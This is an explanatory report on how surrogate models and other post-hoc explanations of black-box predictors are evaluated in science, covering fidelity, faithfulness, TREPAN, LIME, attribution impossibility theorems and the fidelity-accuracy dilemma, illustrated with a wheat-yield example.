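# Learned function, interpretable surrogate and natural phenomenon: how explanations of black-box predictors are assessed in science

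## The phenomenon, the learned function and the surrogate

Machine-learning models now predict the outcomes of many natural processes, from crop yields to the folded shapes of proteins. Many of these models predict well, but nobody can follow how they arrive at their predictions. Researchers who want to understand such a model often build a much simpler model that imitates it, called a surrogate, and study that instead. A surrogate is one kind of post-hoc explanation, which is any account of a model produced after training.

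Scientists rarely explain a model out of interest in the model alone. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, cite examples of post-hoc explanation from neuroscience, physics, economics, medicine and sociology, and in each field scientists hope to learn about the thing the model predicts. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, observe that researchers know they are describing a model but often imply that the effects they find also hold in the world. A surrogate can therefore go wrong by differing from the model, from the phenomenon, or from both.

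### An example

An agronomist wants to know how wheat yield depends on weather and soil. For each of a few thousand fields, she records the rainfall over the growing season, the nitrogen in the soil and dozens of other quantities, which together form a list x. At harvest she weighs the grain to get the yield y. A learning algorithm then adjusts the numerical settings (the weights) of a neural network until the network's outputs come close to the recorded yields. The finished network turns any x into a predicted yield h(x). The function h is the learned function, or the model. People usually call it a "black box" when nobody can follow how it produces its predictions.

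She cannot learn anything useful about rainfall from the network's weights. So she makes a second data set with the same fields, but with the network's prediction h(x) in place of each measured yield. She then fits a small decision tree, the surrogate g, to this data set. A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, with a number at the end of each branch. A tree with one question might predict 3 tonnes per hectare if less than 300 mm of rain fell, and 6 otherwise. Fitting the surrogate takes a few lines of code. R Documentation's *TreeSurrogate {iml}* describes a version in the R package iml that allows at most two questions in a row by default.

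The second step uses no measured yields. They affect the tree only through the network, and the agronomist could just as well fit the tree to predictions for fields that nobody has harvested.

### Supervised learning and its error measures

Training on cases with known outcomes is called supervised learning. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write it as a search through a set H of candidate functions for the one with the lowest average error on n recorded cases:

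$$h = \arg\min_{h' \in H} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} S(h'(x_i),\, y_i)$$

S measures error. For a continuous outcome such as yield, S is commonly the squared difference, which makes the average the mean squared error (MSE). For neural networks, the search is numerical and usually stops before reaching the true minimum, so h is a good function from H but seldom the best one.

Fitting a surrogate is the same kind of problem with two substitutions. The search runs through a set I of readable functions (decision trees of depth three, say), and the model's outputs stand where the measured outcomes stood:

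$$g = \arg\min_{g' \in I} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} S(g'(x_j),\, h(x_j))$$

The same S that measured accuracy, meaning agreement with outcomes, now measures fidelity, meaning agreement with the model.

A flexible model can come close to its training records by memorising them, so a low error there proves little. Researchers therefore split the records, train on one part and measure the error on the rest, the test data. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example with real records from Portuguese schools, where the task is to predict a pupil's mathematics grade on a scale from 0 to 20. A straight line that uses only the pupil's grade in Portuguese has a test MSE of 16.0. A three-layer neural network that uses every available attribute has 8.9. Taking square roots puts these back into grade points, 4.0 against roughly 3.0. (The network had more inputs as well as more flexibility, so the comparison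 does not show how much of the gain came from which.)

R-squared puts the MSE on a scale that does not depend on units. It is one minus the ratio of the MSE to the variance of the outcomes, so it is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. For a surrogate tree, the R package instead computes one minus the ratio of the variance of the differences between the tree's and the black box's predictions to the variance of the black box's predictions. An R-squared of 0.9 for a surrogate tree therefore measures how closely the tree matches the network's predictions, not how well it predicts outcomes for wheat.

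Test data come from the same source as the training data, so a low test error shows only what *Learning from learning machines* (Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues, 2021) calls generalisation, which is good performance on more of the same kind of data. Extrapolation is good performance on data of a different kind, such as crop yields in a drought worse than any on record. The paper compares planetary models that fitted epicycles, which predicted well for their time but failed on new kinds of data, with Newtonian mechanics, which held far outside the domain where Newton found it.

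### What f stands for

The agronomist's records are data, which are distinct from the phenomenon she is studying. *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) draws this distinction using the melting point of lead. Someone who measures it repeatedly, with one good thermometer and one sample, gets slightly different readings, and these are the data. Each reading depends on the purity of the sample, the placing of the thermometer, when the observer noticed the melting, and much else that no single theory could cover. The phenomenon is that lead melts at about 327 °C, which a theory of molecular structure can explain. Scientists cannot read this off any one measurement, so they infer it from the varying readings with the help of assumptions about the errors.

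Bogen and Woodward describe phenomena both as parts of the world that do not depend on the investigator and as things that correspond to patterns in data sets. *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets* (McAllister, 1997) argues that these two descriptions are incompatible. *Data and phenomena* (Woodward, 2011) restates and defends the distinction between data and phenomena. The distinction matters here however that dispute is resolved, because a learning algorithm fits data. If the scales in one wet district read high, the network will learn that error along with the effect of rain.

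Writing the phenomenon as a function f of the inputs requires several assumptions. Freiesleben and colleagues treat a phenomenon as a real-world process whose interesting aspects can be described by random variables. They assume that the chosen variables characterise it fully and that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. In the wheat example, this means that somebody has already decided what to measure and that the relation between the measurements and yield does not change from year to year.

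Two fields with identical measurements x can have different yields y, so no function of x gives y exactly. The usual solution is to define f(x) as the mean yield of all fields with measurements x. Under squared error, this mean is also the optimal predictor, the function of x with the lowest expected error, so it is what the training of h aims at. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) makes a stronger claim, describing deep learning as an automated search for a function that approximates the true function generating the data. It adds that nobody can know in advance whether the true function lies in the family that the algorithm searches. However, the statistics do not establish that f generates the data. An average over fields summarises how yield varies with rainfall, but it does not produce the yield, and two quite different biological mechanisms could have the same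 f. Oh and Jin reserve the word "structure" for what f leaves out, the causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation of the phenomenon.

### Opacity and Oh's three functions

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if X does not know at t "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the ...". It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2019) takes the relevant elements to be the steps of a justification, so a process is opaque to someone who lacks access to the reasons for believing its output.

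On this definition, opacity is always relative to a person, as Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. A tree with one question is transparent to almost anyone, but one with ten thousand is not. A model can be opaque even when nothing about it is secret. Every weight in the school-grades network can be inspected, but a large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the others. Humphreys later extended the idea to neural networks as "representational opacity", which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses. This means that a network's internal representations may not correspond to any concept that people have words for. The training process can also be opaque, since even designers with full access to it may not understand how the network learns, according to *How Complexity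 Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026).

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) compares two ways to respond, using three functions: the true function of the phenomenon, the learned function, and an interpretable approximation to the learned function. This report calls them f, h and g.

On the first route, the scientist restricts H from the start to functions that people can read, such as short trees or linear formulas. Then h is its own explanation, there is no g, and the only approximation is that of f by h. On the post-hoc route, H can contain any function, the algorithm picks the one that predicts best, and the scientist afterwards chooses g from a separate space of possible explanations. This keeps the black box's accuracy for prediction, which is usually why scientists take this route, but it adds a second approximation, of h by g.

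Oh simplifies the scheme by assuming that the training data accurately represent the population, which sets aside the faulty scales. The scheme also covers only supervised models whose workings are open to inspection, and it excludes explanation methods that do no better than chance. Within those limits, Oh defends post-hoc explanation and complains that critics tend to ask only how well g matches h, when in science it is more important how g and h each relate to f.

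### Kinds of surrogate

Surrogates differ in how much of the model they cover. A global surrogate, such as the agronomist's tree, approximates h over the whole range of inputs. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) study a richer version, in which the tree divides the inputs into regions and each region has its own small additive model instead of a single number. A local surrogate approximates h only near one case. The best-known example is LIME, which usually fits a linear model to the black box's outputs at points close to that case. This linear model might show how the predicted yield of one field would change with a little more rain, but it could be badly wrong about a field in another climate.

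Surrogates also differ in form. A rule set contains statements such as "if rainfall is under 300 mm and nitrogen is low, the yield is poor". Any decision tree can be rewritten as a rule set, though the reverse does not hold. The computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou distinguished extracting rules to understand a network from extracting them to get accurate, readable rules about the network's subject. A surrogate can also be a formula. Symbolic regression, which searches algebraic expressions for one that fits, has recovered equations for physical systems from observations of a few meaningful variables. A scientist can run the same search on the outputs of a trained network.

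Many popular explanations are not surrogates in this sense. A feature score is a number that expresses how much an input matters to the model, for instance 0.6 for rainfall and 0.3 for nitrogen. Nobody can compute the yield of a new field from those two numbers. Burkart and Huber class such methods as explanators, which they insist are not predictors. Because a surrogate makes predictions, one can measure its error against both h and y, which is impossible with a list of scores alone. The distinction is not sharp, since the coefficients of a linear surrogate also serve as feature scores, and Burkart and Huber themselves class Shapley values as explanators but SHAP, a method for computing them, as a local surrogate.

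Engineers use "surrogate" in yet another sense, to mean a fast stand-in for a slow computer simulation, such as one of the air flowing over a wing. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) distinguish this data-driven emulator from the readable proxy of explainable machine learning, and note that the emulator is often a black box itself. In the present notation, an engineer's surrogate is closer to an h than to a g, and it approximates another program.

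### Three comparisons

Comparing the surrogate g with the learned function h gives the surrogate's fidelity. Comparing h with the phenomenon f gives the model's accuracy, and comparing g with f gives the surrogate's accuracy. Since f is unknown, the last two comparisons use measured outcomes y in its place.

The score of the surrogate g against the learned function h, and the score of h against the outcome y, do not determine the score of g against y. The invented figures below are for four test fields, in tonnes per hectare. The surrogate is the one-question tree, and the figures include two possible harvests.

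| Rainfall (mm) | Model h | Surrogate g | Yield y, harvest A | Yield y, harvest B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 280 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 340 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 410 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The tree's MSE against the network is 1 (an R-squared of 0.69) in either harvest, and the network's MSE against the yields is 0.5 in either harvest. But the tree's MSE against the yields is 0.5 in harvest A, the same as the network's, and 2.5 in harvest B, five times the network's. An agronomist who knew only the tree's fidelity to the network and the network's accuracy could not tell which harvest she had.

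She could find out by checking the tree against the harvest, but that wouldn't show whether the tree is right about anything besides the numbers. The tree splits only on rainfall, and she would like to conclude that water limits wheat in dry fields. Perhaps the dry fields also have poor soil, and the network relied on the soil, while the tree split on rainfall because the two go together. Every score in the example could be the same if that were so. When a surrogate matches its model, and the model matches the measured outcomes, what may anyone conclude about how the surrogate relates to the phenomenon, both numerically and structurally?

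## Measuring a surrogate against the model it approximates

Researchers measure a surrogate's fidelity, its agreement with the model, on a stated set of inputs. If the model sorts inputs into classes, fidelity is usually the share of m inputs that the surrogate g and the model h put in the same class:

$$\text{fidelity}(g,h) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[g(x_j) = h(x_j)]$$

The term in the sum is 1 where the two agree and 0 where they do not. If the outputs are numbers, such as yields or probabilities, researchers usually measure disagreement instead, as a mean squared difference. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, writes it as

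$$D_\mu(g,h) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\left[(g(X) - h(X))^2\right]$$

where μ is the distribution from which the evaluator draws the inputs. Changing μ changes the score, even though g and h stay the same. Suppose that 90 of the agronomist's 100 test fields are wet, and that her tree's mean squared disagreement with the network is 0.2 on those and 5 on the ten dry ones. Overall it is 0.68, which is no guide for a farmer in a dry region.

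Burger found in an experiment that surrogates matched a neural network less closely near the locations they were meant to explain than over the wider neighbourhood. He trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, picked 50 locations where the network was close to undecided, and fitted a simple logistic model around each. The mean squared difference between the network's and the surrogate's probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood of random points, but 0.1094 close to the location being explained. Only about 4% of the random points fell that close, so they hardly affected the overall average.

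A fidelity score also needs a baseline. If a screening model classifies 98% of patients as healthy, a surrogate that classifies everyone as healthy has 98% fidelity but explains nothing. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes one remedy, computing fidelity separately for each class. Burger's remedy is a skill score, which works like R-squared but lets the evaluator choose the reference prediction. With a constant prediction as the reference, his surrogates scored 0.742 over the neighbourhood and 0.258 near its centre.

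### TREPAN

Since fitting a surrogate takes no measured outcomes, its builder can make up any input she likes and ask the model for the output. TREPAN, an algorithm that Craven and Shavlik introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), uses this to grow a decision tree from a trained network:

1. The network labels all the training examples, and its labels replace the recorded ones.
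2. The tree starts as a single leaf. At each step TREPAN picks the leaf n with the largest value of reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on them. The tree therefore grows where it can gain the most agreement.
3. TREPAN needs examples to choose a question for that leaf. Ordinary tree algorithms run short of them, because every split divides the records further. TREPAN makes up new inputs that fit all the answers on the path to the leaf, and the network labels those too. In the experiments it used at least 1,000 examples for every split.
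4. It finds the best yes-or-no question and then tries to extend it to an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold".
5. A leaf stays a leaf if further queries show, with high confidence, that nearly all the inputs reaching it get the same class. The whole tree stops growing at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

They tested it on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters in DNA, recognising protein-coding regions in DNA, and classifying members of the US Congress by their votes. For comparison, they trained C4.5, a standard decision-tree algorithm, directly on the recorded outcomes. All the figures are percentages of test examples.

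| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The extracted trees predicted better than the C4.5 trees on every problem, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also small, averaging 10 questions on protein coding against 155 for C4.5. The promoter trees' predictions matched the recorded classes more often than they matched the predictions of the network the trees came from.

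These networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, however, and Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, went on to apply it to groups of networks, to a network that predicted exchange rates and to one that controlled elevators. A recent counterpart gives the work to a language model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the language model could query a clinical model but not look inside it, and took a median of 16 minutes per audit. Its surrogates differed from the clinical models by 0.126 on average in log-odds, against 0.186 for a human analyst's. (For a patient with a predicted risk near 50%, 0.126 is about three percentage points.)

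### LIME

TREPAN approximates the whole model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which explains a single prediction. One of the paper's examples is a classifier that decides whether a newsgroup message is about Christianity or atheism.

LIME first describes the message x in terms that a person can read, here a list with a 1 for each word present. It then makes thousands of variants by deleting words at random and runs the classifier on each one. A variant z counts for more the closer it is to the original message. Its weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where D is a distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. Finally, LIME fits a linear model with weights w to the classifier's outputs:

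$$\min_{w} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(h(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2$$

Here z′ is the list of ones and zeros for the variant z, and at most K of the weights can be nonzero. An exact search for the best K words would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

For the newsgroup classifier, the words with large weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out messages from the same newsgroups, but on only 57.3% of a new collection of web pages about the two subjects. The explanation was useful because it described the model correctly, including its reliance on irrelevant words.

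To test whether LIME finds the features a model uses, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained review classifiers that relied on at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words each prediction depended on. LIME recovered over 90% of those words. They also describe two cases where LIME must fail. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches can express the reason, and if the model is strongly curved even close to the input x, no linear surrogate will fit.

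Ribeiro and colleagues remark that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. This is true if g matches h everywhere, but Burger's crescents show that a good average score does not guarantee local fidelity.

A surrogate fitted to made-up inputs can also mostly describe how the model treats cases that cannot occur. Burger perturbed census records by adding random noise to age, education, working hours, capital gains and capital losses. About 73% of the resulting records were physically impossible, whether or not the noise preserved the correlations between the features. Many people have no capital gains or losses, so adding symmetrical noise makes each of those zeros negative half the time.

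### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, treat the choice of a surrogate as a compromise between fidelity, complexity (such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights) and coverage, the size of the region where the surrogate is supposed to hold. A shallow tree that covers the whole input space will usually miss much of what a complicated model does. Its builder can deepen the tree until it fits, which makes it hard to read, or shrink the region until a shallow tree is enough. But almost any smooth function is approximately linear in a small enough region, and a description that holds only there is of little use.

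Poyiadzi and colleagues measured coverage as the radius of a circle around one input to a neural network, and fitted a logistic model inside circles of different sizes. As the radius shrank, fidelity rose and then levelled off. The weight on one feature changed from positive in the largest circle to negative in the smaller ones.

With wheat, too, more rain might go with a higher predicted yield across all fields but a lower one around a waterlogged field. Surrogates fitted to these two regions would both describe the network correctly within them, so the effect of rain on the prediction depends on the region. Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend fitting surrogates over a range of radii rather than just one.

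### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity compares outputs. Faithfulness is whether an explanation correctly reports what the model relies on or computes. (Usage varies. Ribeiro and colleagues call a surrogate "locally faithful" when its outputs match the model's nearby, which is fidelity in the terms used here.)

Suppose the agronomist's network predicts 6 tonnes per hectare with enough nitrogen and 3 without, while her tree predicts 6 above 300 mm of rain and 3 otherwise. If her dry test fields are exactly the ones that lack nitrogen, the tree has perfect fidelity on those test fields but is wrong about what the network relies on. She can find this out by raising the nitrogen value in one dry field's record to a sufficient level, because the network's prediction then goes from 3 to 6 and the tree's stays at 3.

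Editing a model's inputs and observing its outputs does not always reveal which steps it performs. For example, one program can add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another computes n(n+1)/2. Both give the same output for every possible input, so no query can show which one adds the numbers one at a time. To find out, researchers have to examine or change the model's internals.

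In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) investigated how often models with matching outputs rely on different parts of their input. They compared eleven language models, treating each as a possible surrogate for the others. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each pair, the researchers measured how well one model's confidence predicted the other's, then removed one sentence at a time from the prompts to see whether the same removals shifted both models' answers. The median squared correlation was 0.718 for the confidence scores and 0.451 for the effects of the removals. Part of the difference arises because two models that are usually right will agree for that reason alone. When the researchers looked only at questions that both models answered correctly, the correlation was higher for the removal effects than for the confidence scores.

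Surrogates of equal fidelity can also give different explanations of the same model. Burger changed how LIME sampled its variants for 250 predictions about census records. The surrogates' weights changed, but how much they disagreed with the model did not change to a comparable degree.

### Surrogates on unfamiliar inputs

If a surrogate matches its model for the wrong reasons, the two should differ on inputs unlike those used to build the surrogate. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, looked for such differences in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets to predict which closing bracket comes next. They then simplified part of each network, for example by using only a few dimensions to represent the vectors that determine which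 earlier brackets it attends to. Researchers often do this to make a network easier to interpret.

With only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's. Anyone who had studied only the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

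By contrast, a simplification that made the network attend to one earlier bracket at a time slightly improved its performance on strings with deeper nesting than any in training. On every other test, the simplified network matched the original.

In a more realistic experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained networks to complete Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on programming languages outside the training data, but no less well on more deeply nested Java. The networks were all small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs might close some of the gaps, so the results apply most directly to surrogates fitted only to familiar data.

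Driving poses a further problem, because each decision changes the inputs that come next. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, wrote two controllers for simulated cars and recorded the controllers' behaviour on five tracks. They grew a large decision tree to predict each controller's choice of acceleration, pruned it to get a series of smaller trees, and used the trees to control the cars. Medium-sized trees failed less often than the largest ones. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, says they were about twice as good at avoiding crashes, even though the largest trees matched the controller's choice in over 99.9% of unseen cases.

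The reason is unclear. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees with fewer leaves change acceleration less often and so drive more smoothly. The trees averaged between one and four failures per hundred runs, so the factor of two rests on few events. Still, even a tiny error rate could matter, because a wrong choice puts the car in a situation that the controller would have avoided, and the tree was trained on few examples of what to do there. The tree's fidelity can therefore differ between situations that arise when the controller drives and those that arise when the tree drives, and Bewley asks researchers to say which fidelity they mean. He adds that someone who wants a tree only to understand the controller has no reason to let the tree drive.

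### Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

Researchers cannot measure the fidelity of feature scores, also called feature attributions, the way they measure a tree's. Some instead rely on methods with attractive mathematical properties. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that two such properties do not give users what they expect. A method is complete if the scores for a prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average output over some baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function. SHAP, which uses Shapley values from game theory, and integrated gradients both have these properties.

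The difficulty arises even in a model h that predicts yield from rainfall alone. For a field with 300 mm of rain and a baseline of 500 mm, completeness requires the score for rainfall to be h(300) − h(500). Suppose one network predicts 4 tonnes at every level of rainfall, while another predicts a yield that rises steeply through 4 tonnes at 300 mm, peaks, and falls back to 4 tonnes at 500 mm. Rainfall scores zero in both, although only the first network ignores it near 300 mm. The score depends on the prediction at the distant baseline, which in a flexible model can take any value, whatever the model's behaviour near 300 mm.

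The general theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the model behaves as one feature varies near x, and who has two candidate answers. She applies some rule that picks an answer from the attribution alone. Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's chances of being right when one or the other answer is true, each taken for the worst model in question. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

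and a coin toss does equally well. The theorem requires that the method be complete and linear, that the baseline include values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to join the behaviour near x to simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the last condition and linear models do not.

The worst case described by a theorem may not arise in the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight standard data sets and tested whether attributions showed if the output was sensitive to a feature and which way to change the feature to raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Simple local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random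 guessing.

They propose instead to query the model directly, many times, about the specific question. They calculate that, under an assumption about how fast the output can change, about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether any of ten features affects the output, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects caught.

If rainfall and nitrogen are correlated, one network may rely on rainfall and another, equally accurate, on nitrogen. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking of them can be faithful to each network, stay the same across networks and order every pair of features.

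### Testing faithfulness by intervention

Recent work tests explanations by changing something and checking whether the model responds as the explanation implies. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to explanations written by a language model. Its system splits a draft explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the model being explained. To test the claim that a game-playing program made a pickaxe in order to gather iron, for example, the system can remove the iron from the scene and check whether the program still makes the pickaxe. It then removes or rewrites the claims that fail.

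To score the final explanations, Kim and colleagues had another language model use them to predict what the program would do in altered scenes, and then ran the program to check. The predictions were right 46% of the time, against 20% for the strongest competing method and 18% when the model that wrote the explanation was only asked to reflect on its draft. The tests differ between explanations, so these figures can be used to compare methods but do not measure the share of claims that are true. Kim and colleagues also warn that on familiar tables of data, an evaluator can often guess a model's output from general knowledge, which makes a poor explanation look faithful.

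Testing claims about a network's internal steps requires changing something inside the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a method that describes an internal state in words and checks the description by reconstructing the state from it. A description might include the claims that the state responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the state, so the reconstruction could succeed even if the second is false. Altering the state and watching the output would test the second claim.

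*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) turns such tests into a score for a simplified causal model of a network. The tester sets some of the simplified model's variables to the values they take on another input, makes the matching replacement among the network's neurons, and compares the results. The score still depends on a choice of distribution, this time over interventions. *CAuSE* (2025) uses similar replacements to train an explainer to respond to them as the classifier does.

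Edited inputs have the same weakness as LIME's variants, since a model may react to an unnatural input in ways that reveal little about how it handles natural ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a language model on texts with words masked out, so that a missing word is a normal input. The model's predictions also pass through a layer of named concepts. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. A scientist who already has a trained black box would have to train a new model to use this approach.

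## How fidelity to the model and accuracy about the phenomenon trade off

Suppose the agronomist's network predicts a poor harvest for a field that did well. Her tree must either predict a poor harvest too, and repeat the network's mistake, or predict a good one, and depart from the network. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma.

Zhou had met the problem in practice. A year earlier, he and two colleagues had published an algorithm for extracting rules from neural networks. With some settings its rules had high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and with others the reverse. The usual checklist for judging extracted rules, known as FACC, did not help anyone choose, because it listed both fidelity and accuracy among its four criteria. (The others were consistency, meaning that rules from separate training runs classify cases alike, and comprehensibility.)

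Zhou also noted that several researchers had extracted rules that predicted better than the networks they came from. Increasing the fidelity of such rules to 100% would reduce their accuracy to the network's.

### Rules "using" a network and rules "for" a network

Zhou argued that researchers were confusing two goals. Those who extract rules *using* a network want an accurate predictor that people can read, and the network is only a tool for getting one, so they should judge the rules by accuracy alone. Those who extract rules *for* a network want to understand the network, so they should judge the rules by fidelity alone. For this second goal, rules that predict better than the network are worse, because they cannot show how the network works.

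LIME revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on message headers. A surrogate that ignored the headers might well have predicted better on new web pages, but it would have hidden this fault.

On this view, a compromise between fidelity and accuracy is useful to no one. Bewley, who extends the dilemma to programs that control things like cars, agrees that no coherent compromise exists. But the argument concerns single cases where the network is wrong. How much the two criteria conflict over a whole data set depends on how often the network is wrong and whether the surrogate differs from it in those cases.

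### Two classes

When there are only two classes, the surrogate g is wrong in two situations: the model h is right and g disagrees with it, or h is wrong and g agrees with it. Adding up the probabilities gives

$$\text{error}(g) = \text{error}(h) + \text{disagreement}(g,h) - 2P(h \text{ errs and } g \text{ disagrees with } h)$$

Suppose the network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 test fields and the tree disagrees with it on 100. The network is then 90% accurate and the tree has 90% fidelity. If the disagreements are exactly the network's errors, the tree is right about every field. If they are all on fields the network classified correctly, the tree is wrong about 200. The tree's accuracy can therefore be anything from 80% to 100%. If the disagreements were unrelated to the network's errors, about ten would be on fields the network misclassified, and the tree would be about 82% accurate.

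The surrogate is more accurate than the model exactly when the model is wrong in more than half of the cases where they disagree.

Published scores are enough to work out how often a surrogate is right where its model is wrong. On the promoter problem from DNA, Craven and Shavlik's networks had an error rate of 9.4%, the TREPAN trees disagreed with them on 14.3% of examples, and the trees' own error rate was 12.4%. The networks were wrong and the trees right on (9.4 + 14.3 − 12.4)/2, or about 5.7%, of examples. The trees corrected about three-fifths of the networks' errors but introduced more new errors than they corrected. On all four TREPAN problems, the network was wrong in between 27% and 40% of the disagreements, well above its overall error rate each time. The trees therefore tended to disagree with the networks where the networks were more likely to be wrong, but not often enough to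 be more accurate overall.

With more than two classes, a surrogate can disagree with a model's wrong prediction and still be wrong. It then loses fidelity without gaining accuracy, so the equation gives only a lower limit on the surrogate's error.

Conversely, accuracy constrains fidelity. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) give the example of three separately trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of cases, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%, even though neither was trained to imitate it. Some of a surrogate's fidelity may likewise come simply from the surrogate and the black box both being right.

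### Squared error

For numerical predictions, write g − y as (g − h) + (h − y) and square it. On average,

$$E(g-y)^2 = E(g-h)^2 + E(h-y)^2 + 2E[(g-h)(h-y)]$$

The surrogate's error is its disagreement with the model, plus the model's error, plus a cross term that can be positive or negative. The cross term explains why the tree's error differs between the two harvests in the table of four test fields, even though its disagreement with the network was 1 and the network's error was 0.5 in both. In harvest A, the network predicted too little for the driest field and too much for the wettest, and the tree shifted both predictions in the right direction. The cross term was therefore −1 and the tree's error was 0.5. In harvest B, the network predicted too much for the driest field and too little for the wettest, so the tree shifted both predictions in the wrong direction. The cross term was +1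 and the tree's error was 2.5.

Part of the model's error is noise that no function of the inputs could predict. Recall that f(x) is the average outcome at x. Around that average, the noise is as likely to push the cross term up as down, and over many cases it cancels out. (In four fields it need not.) This leaves

$$2E[(g-h)(h-f)]$$

where h − f is the model's systematic error, meaning the amount by which it is wrong on average at each input. If h is the optimal predictor, h − f is zero everywhere and so is the cross term. The surrogate's error then equals its disagreement with the model plus a constant, and whichever surrogate has the higher fidelity also has the higher accuracy. Under squared error, then, Zhou's dilemma comes entirely from the model's systematic error. A noisy outcome that the network failed to predict is no reason for the surrogate to depart from it.

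When the model predicts classes, fidelity and accuracy are less closely linked, even if the model is optimal. Suppose one tree differs from the optimal classifier on 5% of fields, all of them ones where the classifier has a 95% chance of being right. Each difference turns a 5% risk of error into a 95% risk, so the tree's error rate is 4.5 percentage points higher than the classifier's. Another tree differs on 10% of fields, but only where the classifier has a 55% chance of being right, so its error rate is only 1 point higher. The second tree has lower fidelity but is more accurate, because it differs only where the classifier is almost as likely to be wrong as right.

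### When the phenomenon is simpler than the model

A trained network is never exactly optimal, and sometimes the phenomenon is simple enough for the surrogate to describe it exactly. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a theorem that covers this case. They were studying what happens when a strong model learns from labels that a weaker model produced. OpenAI researchers had found that GPT-4, trained on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, outperformed GPT-2. Mathematically this is the same situation as fitting a surrogate g to a model h, and in the present notation the theorem is

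$$E(g-f)^2 \le E(h-f)^2 - E(g-h)^2$$

The surrogate is closer to the truth than the model is, by at least the amount of their disagreement.

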